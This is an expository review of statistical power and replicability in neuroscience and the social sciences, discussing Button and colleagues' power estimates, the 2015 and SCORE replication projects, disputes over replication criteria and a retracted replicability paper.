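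Lengersdorff and Lamm (2025), in *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?*, dispute the common conclusion that a significant result from a low-powered test deserves less belief. They point out that this argument, though meant as a criticism of frequentist tests, is inconsistent with frequentist theory. In a summary for general readers, they explain that even a low-powered test can provide evidence worth taking seriously in a Bayesian analysis.

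The PPV is a sound guide to a collection of significant results, but a reader who knows a study's exact p-value can judge that study more accurately. Suppose two studies each report a p-value of exactly .05, one with 28 people per group and the other with 175. In both, that p-value is about 2.4 times as probable if d is 0.30 as if there is no effect. With R = 0.25, the probability of a real effect is a little under 40% in either case, despite the difference in power. The larger study has the higher PPV because it more often produces p-values far below .05.

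### Power in neuroscience

Button and her colleagues then estimated the power of neuroscience studies. Cohen had assumed small, medium and large effects, but Button's team took the effect from a meta-analysis of each question and calculated the power of the individual studies to detect it. They found 49 neuroscience meta-analyses published in 2011, which covered 730 studies.

Median power was .21. The distribution had two peaks. Almost half of the studies had power below .20, but average power exceeded .90 in seven meta-analyses. If the pooled effects were right, about 254 of the 730 studies should have been significant, but 349 were. This excess suggests that some non-significant results went unpublished or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance.

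Because brain imaging and animal research were poorly represented, Button and colleagues added data from both. In 461 studies of abnormal brain volume, median power was only .08. The animal data came from two sets of studies on sex differences in maze navigation. The water-maze studies had a median power of .18 and averaged 22 animals each, but needed 134 to reach .80. The radial-maze studies had a median power of .31 and averaged 24 animals each, but needed 68. The two sets used 420 and 514 animals in total, several times what one adequate study of each question would have needed, even though small studies are sometimes defended as a way to spare animals.

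These power estimates depend on the pooled effects, which may themselves be inflated. If a literature contained only the significant studies from the worked example, the pooled effect would be 0.67 and the method would put their power at about .71 instead of .20. Button and colleagues acknowledged this bias and concluded that true power was probably even lower than they had found.

An error in the other direction is also possible, because a study's main question may differ from the meta-analysis's. In an earlier critique, on the same page as *Power Failure Revisited*, Schimmack gives the example of a study of 12 depressed patients and 5 healthy people. The study's main results were very strong, with z-scores of 3.84 to 4.60, but the meta-analysis used a secondary correlation for which power was only about .30.

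### Differences between subfields

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, objected to summarising such varied research with one number. According to them, the figure of .21 came from the median-sized study in each meta-analysis. When they calculated power for all 730 studies, the median was .23. They also divided the studies by subject:

| Type of study | Studies | Median power |
|---|---|---|
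| Candidate-gene | 234 | .11 |
| Treatment trials | 145 | .20 |
| Brain imaging | 65 | .32 |
| Neurochemistry | 50 | .47 |
| Psychology | 198 | .50 |
| Miscellaneous | 38 | .57 |

Candidate-gene studies test whether variants of one chosen gene are associated with a trait or an illness. They made up almost a third of the sample, and later work showed that single genes usually have trivial effects on complex traits. The low overall median power is therefore due in large part to one research programme with a poor record. Still, median power in treatment trials was slightly below the overall median, and even in psychology half of the studies had at most a 50% chance of detecting the pooled effect.

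Nord and colleagues also excluded seven meta-analyses that had found no significant effect, which raised the median power to .30. There is a case for this, because power is undefined when no effect exists. But a small real effect can also produce a non-significant pooled result, and removing those cases makes the remaining studies look better powered than the field as a whole.

In *May the power be with you*, a commentary on this reanalysis, Algermissen and Mehler (2018) questioned the 13% or so of studies that seemed to have power above .80. They argued that, when studies are selected for significance, a high estimate of power is more likely to come from an inflated small effect than from truly high power. Selection can inflate estimates in this way, but they inferred its importance from general assumptions, including that few effects are large, without checking the studies concerned. The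 seven high-powered meta-analyses in the 2013 sample were all broadly neurological, and some differences between neurological patients and healthy people may well be large enough for a small study to detect.

### How many of the findings are false

Button and colleagues concluded that a significant finding in neuroscience was unlikely to be true. *Power Failure Revisited*, Schimmack's 2026 reanalysis, challenges this. The PPV formula requires the power of tests of real effects. An average over actual studies may also include tests of effects that do not exist, which lower the average because they are significant only 5% of the time. Suppose half of all tests are of nonexistent effects and the rest have power of .35. The average is then .20, but only 12.5% of significant results are false positives.

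The average also sets a limit on the share of false positives, by a formula that Sorić published in 1989:

Maximum share = (1 / mean power − 1) × α / (1 − α)

The share of significant results that are false positives is highest when every test of a real effect succeeds, because the fewest real effects then account for the significant results. If mean power is .21, that share is at most 20%. Schimmack argues that .21 is too low, since it is a median and the formula needs the mean. The expected 254 significant results out of 730 imply a mean of .35, which lowers the maximum to 10%. Using his own statistical model, he estimates the maximum at 13%, with a confidence interval reaching 20%.

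A simple check supports Schimmack's main point. In Button and colleagues' illustration, with R = 0.25 and power of .20, only 8% of all tests would be significant. From their own data they expected 35%, and 48% were significant, so the illustration cannot describe these studies as a whole. It comes much closer to describing the candidate-gene studies, where Schimmack's maximum is 42% and the interval extends to 100%.

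His low figures assume that the risk of a false positive is really 5% and that the pooled effects are accurate. The risk is higher than 5% if researchers try several analyses and report the best. If inflated effects had raised the estimated mean power from .15 to .35, the true maximum would be 30% instead of 10%.

Schimmack argues that the data show little sign of bias because 28% of the studies were significant, close to what his model predicts. But Button and colleagues had counted 349 significant studies, or 48%. Schimmack's figure is lower because he converted each study's estimated power into a z-score instead of using the study's actual result. His 28% is the share of studies with estimated power above .50, and it cannot be used to tell whether researchers selected their results. He acknowledges that the meta-analyses are not a representative sample, so even a correct limit would apply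 to these 49 topics and not to neuroscience in general.

McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2020), in *Average Power*, doubt that such averages are useful. They simulated sets of 30 studies with true power of .50, under conditions more favourable than those in any real literature. In 95% of cases, the estimates of average power ranged from .36 to .64, or from .24 to .70 when only significant studies were available. They also argue that average power does not predict the success of actual replications, which use different sample sizes and often find somewhat different effects. *An Average Power Primer* defends the method against these criticisms. The 2013 sample is much larger than 30 studies, so chance affects its overall median less than it affects the figures for subfields, some of which come from only a few meta-analyses (two for the miscellaneous group).

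### More recent estimates

*Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions for mood, anxiety, and psychotic disorders* later analysed 47,384 study entries from 10,686 meta-analyses and found that median power to detect the pooled effects was .23, close to the 2013 figure. Power was lowest, at .07 to .13, in trials that compared two active treatments, where the difference is likely to be small. Adequately powered trials found smaller effects than underpowered ones, as expected if low power inflates effects, but the difference was only about 0.06 standard deviations. This is far less than the inflation in the worked example, perhaps because the meta-analyses also included many trials with non-significant results.

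*Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed more than 500 studies that related differences between people's brains to other differences between those people. It describes low power and a lack of preregistration (publicly recording an analysis plan in advance) as continuing problems. The median sample size was similar to that in psychology as a whole, where reviews put the typical correlation at about .20. Detecting a correlation of that size with power of .80 takes 194 people.

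## What happened when published findings were repeated

If journals mostly publish the luckier results of small studies, anyone who repeats those studies and reports every outcome should find smaller effects and many non-significant results. Two large projects, published in 2015 and 2026, repeated enough studies to test this prediction.

### One hundred psychology studies

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of 270 researchers, reported 100 replications in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The original studies had appeared in 2008 in three leading journals, one covering all of psychology, one social and personality psychology, and one cognitive psychology. The coordinators released the articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal, so that volunteer teams could not simply pick the easiest studies. Teams left 47 of the 158 available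 articles unclaimed, often because the work needed special equipment or participants such as macaques, so the sample leans towards studies that were easier to repeat.

Each team normally repeated the last experiment in the article it was replicating and chose one statistical result in advance as the test. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to review the plan, and publicly registered the plan before collecting data.

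Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result. When those 97 were repeated, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction. The average correlation fell from .403 to .197, and 83% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original.

Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated by this criterion, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology. Tests of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, replicated 22% of the time, compared with 47% for simpler effects. The expertise of the original and replication teams made little difference.

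### The SCORE project

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest later test, which covers much more than psychology. The test was part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. The researchers randomly sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The choice of papers depended on feasibility, so the final sample is not random, and psychology's share rose from 24% to 35%. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

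With each paper counted equally, 49.3% replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), meaning that the new result was significant and showed the original pattern. Another 40% gave a non-significant result, and almost 10% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education contributed only 13 papers, and chance could easily explain the differences between fields.

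The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when replication teams collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing data. One plausible reason is that studies of existing data, such as national surveys, tend to be large, which limits effect inflation.

### What a power of 99.6% means

Both projects described their replications as high-powered. In the 2015 project, average power was 92%, so about 89 of the 97 replications should have succeeded if every original effect was real and accurately estimated. In SCORE, median power was 99.6%. Both figures are the power to detect the effect that the original study reported, so they are too high if that effect was inflated.

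A study of 330 people has power of about .996 to detect a correlation of .25, but only .44 if the true correlation is .10. SCORE's median replication had 545 people, which gives power of only .65 for a correlation of .10. Reaching .80 would take about 780 people. Tyner and colleagues also calculated power for an effect three-quarters as large as the original, and the median was still 94.5% for new data and 83.7% for existing data. That calculation allows for mild inflation of the original effect, but the typical effect shrank by more than half.

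A study with power of .92 to detect an effect has power of about .39 to detect an effect half that size. If all 97 original effects in the 2015 study had been real but half their reported size, about 38 replications would have been significant, which is close to the actual 35. We therefore cannot tell from the success rate alone how many of the effects were not real.

A non-significant replication can still show that the original estimate was too high. If a replication with 545 people finds a correlation of .02, the confidence interval runs from about −.06 to .10, which includes a small effect but excludes a correlation of .25.

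### Criteria for a successful replication

Neither project relied on significance alone. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and their success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table gives eight of them, with the 2015 figures where they exist:

| Criterion | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Original and replication are significant when pooled | 68% | 75% |
| Replication is not significantly below an effect that the original had 33% power to detect | – | 69% |
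| Replication estimate lies in the original's prediction interval | 77% | 51% |
| Researchers judge that it replicated | 39% | 51% |
| Replication is significant in the same direction | 36% | 49% |
| Replication estimate lies in the original's confidence interval | – | 39% |
| Replication data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | – | 35% |
| Original estimate lies in the replication's confidence interval | 47% | 29% |

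SCORE did better than the 2015 project on statistical significance but worse on the two interval criteria that both projects used. Sample size probably explains much of this. In the 2015 project, the median sample was just under 60 participants for the original studies and about 70 for the replications. In SCORE, the medians were 206 and 545. Larger samples make small effects more likely to be significant, and they make differences between a replication and the original easier to detect.

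None of these criteria would give a replication rate of 100% even if the original literature were perfect. If the original and the replication measured exactly the same effect without bias, with SCORE's median sample sizes, the original estimate would lie in the replication's confidence interval only about 69% of the time, because the original has sampling error too.

Researchers still seem to judge whether a replication succeeded by its statistical significance when they aren't told how to judge it. In SCORE, researchers' subjective verdicts correlated .98 with whether the replication was significant. Braver, Thoemmes and Rosenthal (2014), in *Continuously Cumulating Meta-Analysis and Replicability*, trace such misleading criteria to low power combined with the belief in the law of small numbers that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1971. They recommend pooling the original result with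 each new replication. When results are pooled, a replication that misses significance may strengthen the evidence for an effect, as the t of 1.70 did in the 1971 questionnaire.

Pooling works well if the original result was unselected, but it is too lenient if the original was published because it was significant. If there is no effect, only significant results in the predicted direction are published, and each replication is the same size as its original, about a third of these false positives would remain significant after pooling. Only 2.5% would be significant in the same direction in the replication alone. The Open Science Collaboration warned of this problem when reporting its own pooled figure of 68%. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) objected more strongly to pooling the studies within a single paper, which they considered the most harmful reform proposed for psychology.

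Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, objected to the headline figure of 36% on different grounds. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for each replication, the range in which its estimate should fall 95% of the time, given the original estimate and the sampling error in both studies. In the 2015 data, 77% of the replication estimates fell within their intervals.

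With samples as small as those, however, the interval excludes very little. If the original study found a correlation of .40 and both studies had the median sample sizes, any replication estimate between about .07 and .65 would count as consistent. If the original found .27, which is barely significant, the interval would include zero. Errington and colleagues (2021), who used the criterion in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, pointed out that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is to contradict. A post about the reanalysis, *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), acknowledged that many samples were very small even in the replications, so failures are hard to distinguish from expected variation. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* warns more generally that expecting too little of replications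 is as bad as expecting too much.

The complaint from 1971 therefore applies to the headline rates of 36% and 49%, which depend on a threshold and on the size of each replication, but not to the shrinkage in effect sizes. If the original estimates were unbiased, about half of the replications should have found larger effects than the originals, but only about one in six did in 2015 and one in five in SCORE.

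### Why so many replications failed

Low power and selection for significance alone can produce most of this shrinkage. If every true correlation in the 2015 project had been .20, about the average in the replications, an original study of typical size would have had power of about .31. The significant results would have averaged about .34, compared with the published average of .40. This calculation is rough because it treats all the studies as alike, but it suggests that other causes explain fairly little of the average shrinkage.

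The pattern of successful replications also fits. In the 2015 replications, 63% were significant when the original p-value was below .001, but only 2 of 11 were when it was above .04. There is also little doubt that selection occurred. Tyner and colleagues recorded all the results in 200 papers, significant or not, and found that 90% were significant. Without selection, studies would need an average power of at least .90 to reach that rate, even if every hypothesis they tested was true.

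Flexible analysis is harder to separate from selection, because a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best one is also selecting for significance. SCORE measured how much results depend on the choice of analysis. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Most of the rest found no effect or were inconclusive. The original researchers could therefore often have obtained a different answer, but the reanalyses do not show how many of them chose their analysis for its result.

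Some of the original hypotheses were probably false. The p-values of the 64 non-significant replications in 2015 offer a partial check. If none of those effects existed, the p-values would be spread evenly between .05 and 1 and average about .53. If all of the effects existed at half their reported size, the p-values would be concentrated at the low end and average roughly .33. The average that the Open Science Collaboration reported for all replications implies an average of about .46 for the non-significant ones. This suggests that some effects were real but smaller than reported, and many were absent or too small for these samples to detect.

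Surprising findings also replicated less often in 2015, as one would expect if many of them were false. In SCORE, people predicted the outcomes with 76% or 78% accuracy, depending on how their predictions were collected. They may have recognised implausible hypotheses or noticed weak evidence, so their success does not show which explanation is right.

### The dispute over differences between studies

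A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters. *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) argued this and listed replications that seemed far from the original. In one case, the original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The paper concluded that the 2015 data were consistent with quite high reproducibility.

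They estimated how many failures such differences would cause by using data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories had each tried to repeat the same 16 studies. When they treated one laboratory's result as the original and the others as replications, 65.5% of the replications fell within the original's confidence interval. They inferred that more than 34 of the 100 replications in the 2015 project should have failed even if every original effect was real. They also argued that single attempts miss real effects. Many Labs had reported 85% success after pooling its laboratories' results, but only 34% of its individual replications fell within the confidence interval of the published study.

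Gilbert and colleagues' third argument was that unfaithful replications had biased the project towards failure. Before each replication, the Open Science Collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the plan, and 69% did. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time and unendorsed ones 15.4%, which Gilbert and colleagues took as strong evidence of this bias.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the project in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*. Gilbert and colleagues had assumed that if sampling error were the only source of difference, 95% of replications would fall within the original study's confidence interval, but this is true only if the replication has an infinite sample. By the measure used in 2015, the expected rate was 78.5% and the actual rate was 47.4%.

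Anderson and colleagues also rejected the comparison with Many Labs. In about half of Gilbert and colleagues' mismatches between laboratories, the result treated as the replication showed the larger effect, whereas the 2015 replications mostly found smaller effects than the originals. Random differences between laboratories should push results in both directions, so they explain the Many Labs mismatches much better than the smaller effects in the 2015 replications. Many Labs had tested a small, hand-picked set of effects, and a similar project, Many Labs 3, had a success rate of only 30% despite very high power.

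Authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a test of it, which could also explain the endorsement figures. Anderson and colleagues gave a reason for the lack of endorsement in 29 replications. The original authors never replied in 18 cases and had raised concerns in the other 11. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original had almost no correlation with success (r = .015). Of the six replications given as examples of poor copies, three had changes that the original authors had recommended or approved, and a fourth had succeeded.

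Both sides moderated their positions somewhat. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this as agreement that the project gave no grounds for pessimism, but they left out that it gave no grounds for optimism either. Lakens (2016) criticized the confidence-interval criterion itself, calling it "basically impossible to interpret", and thought the 2015 project had probably been wrong to use it.

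Anderson and colleagues had suggested a better test, revising the disputed plans and running them again. Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues (2020) did this in *Many Labs 5* for ten of the 2015 replications whose designs had worried the original authors. Only one of the ten had given a significant result in 2015. The team put the revised plans through formal expert review before collecting data, and reran the 2015 versions for comparison. The median correlation was .05 with the revised plans and .04 with the 2015 ones, against .37 in the original studies. For these ten findings, the flaws that experts had identified do not explain the failures. Unnoticed differences might still matter, but that explanation is harder to defend when fixing the known flaws changed so little.

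SCORE offers some evidence that context can matter elsewhere. Almost 10% of the papers had a significant result in the opposite direction. Sampling error would produce such a result at most 2.5% of the time if every true effect were either absent or in the original direction. Some relationships may reverse between populations or periods, particularly in data about economies and institutions, but biased data or a poorly matched analysis could also produce opposite results.

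### Whether better practice raises replication rates

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to show that better methods solve the replication problem. It described 16 new findings from four laboratories. According to UC Santa Barbara, the work took six years and used preregistration, large samples and faithful replication. The team included prominent advocates of these practices, and the paper attracted wide attention as evidence that the practices work.

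*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in September 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer and an investigation of more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, the measures and analyses behind the main claim had not been preregistered, although the paper had stated that they were. The notice also cited misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and outcome measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023) had described analysis plans from 2018 that instead concerned the "decline effect", in which effects supposedly shrink as researchers repeat a study. An early critique quoted there had found neither a plan to relate replicability to rigorous methods nor a definition of replicability.

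The study could not have shown what difference the recommended practices made anyway, because all four laboratories used them and there was no comparison group. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, reports in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the paper sometimes counted small pilot studies as the original discoveries and sometimes the larger confirmatory studies that followed them. An effect that has already passed a large confirmatory test should be easier to replicate than a first result from a pilot. She also found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots. The retraction removes the evidence that these practices produced high replicability, but it is not evidence that they fail.

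Comparing studies by sample size does not answer the question either. In the 2015 project, original sample size correlated slightly negatively with replication success (−.15). Among the studies from *Psychological Science*, the cognitive ones had a median of about 23 participants and replicated 53% of the time, while the social ones had a median of about 76 and replicated 29% of the time. Cognitive psychologists often study larger effects and test each participant under several conditions, which gives them more power with fewer people. A larger sample should still help when the question and design stay the same, but the studies in the 2015 project differed in both.

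SCORE found no significant trend in replication success across papers published from 2009 to 2018 (p = .14). With an average of about 16 papers per year, it could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and most of those papers predate the larger samples that psychologists now use. The Center for Open Science suggests that reforms over the past ten years may have since raised replication rates, but SCORE did not sample papers published after 2018.
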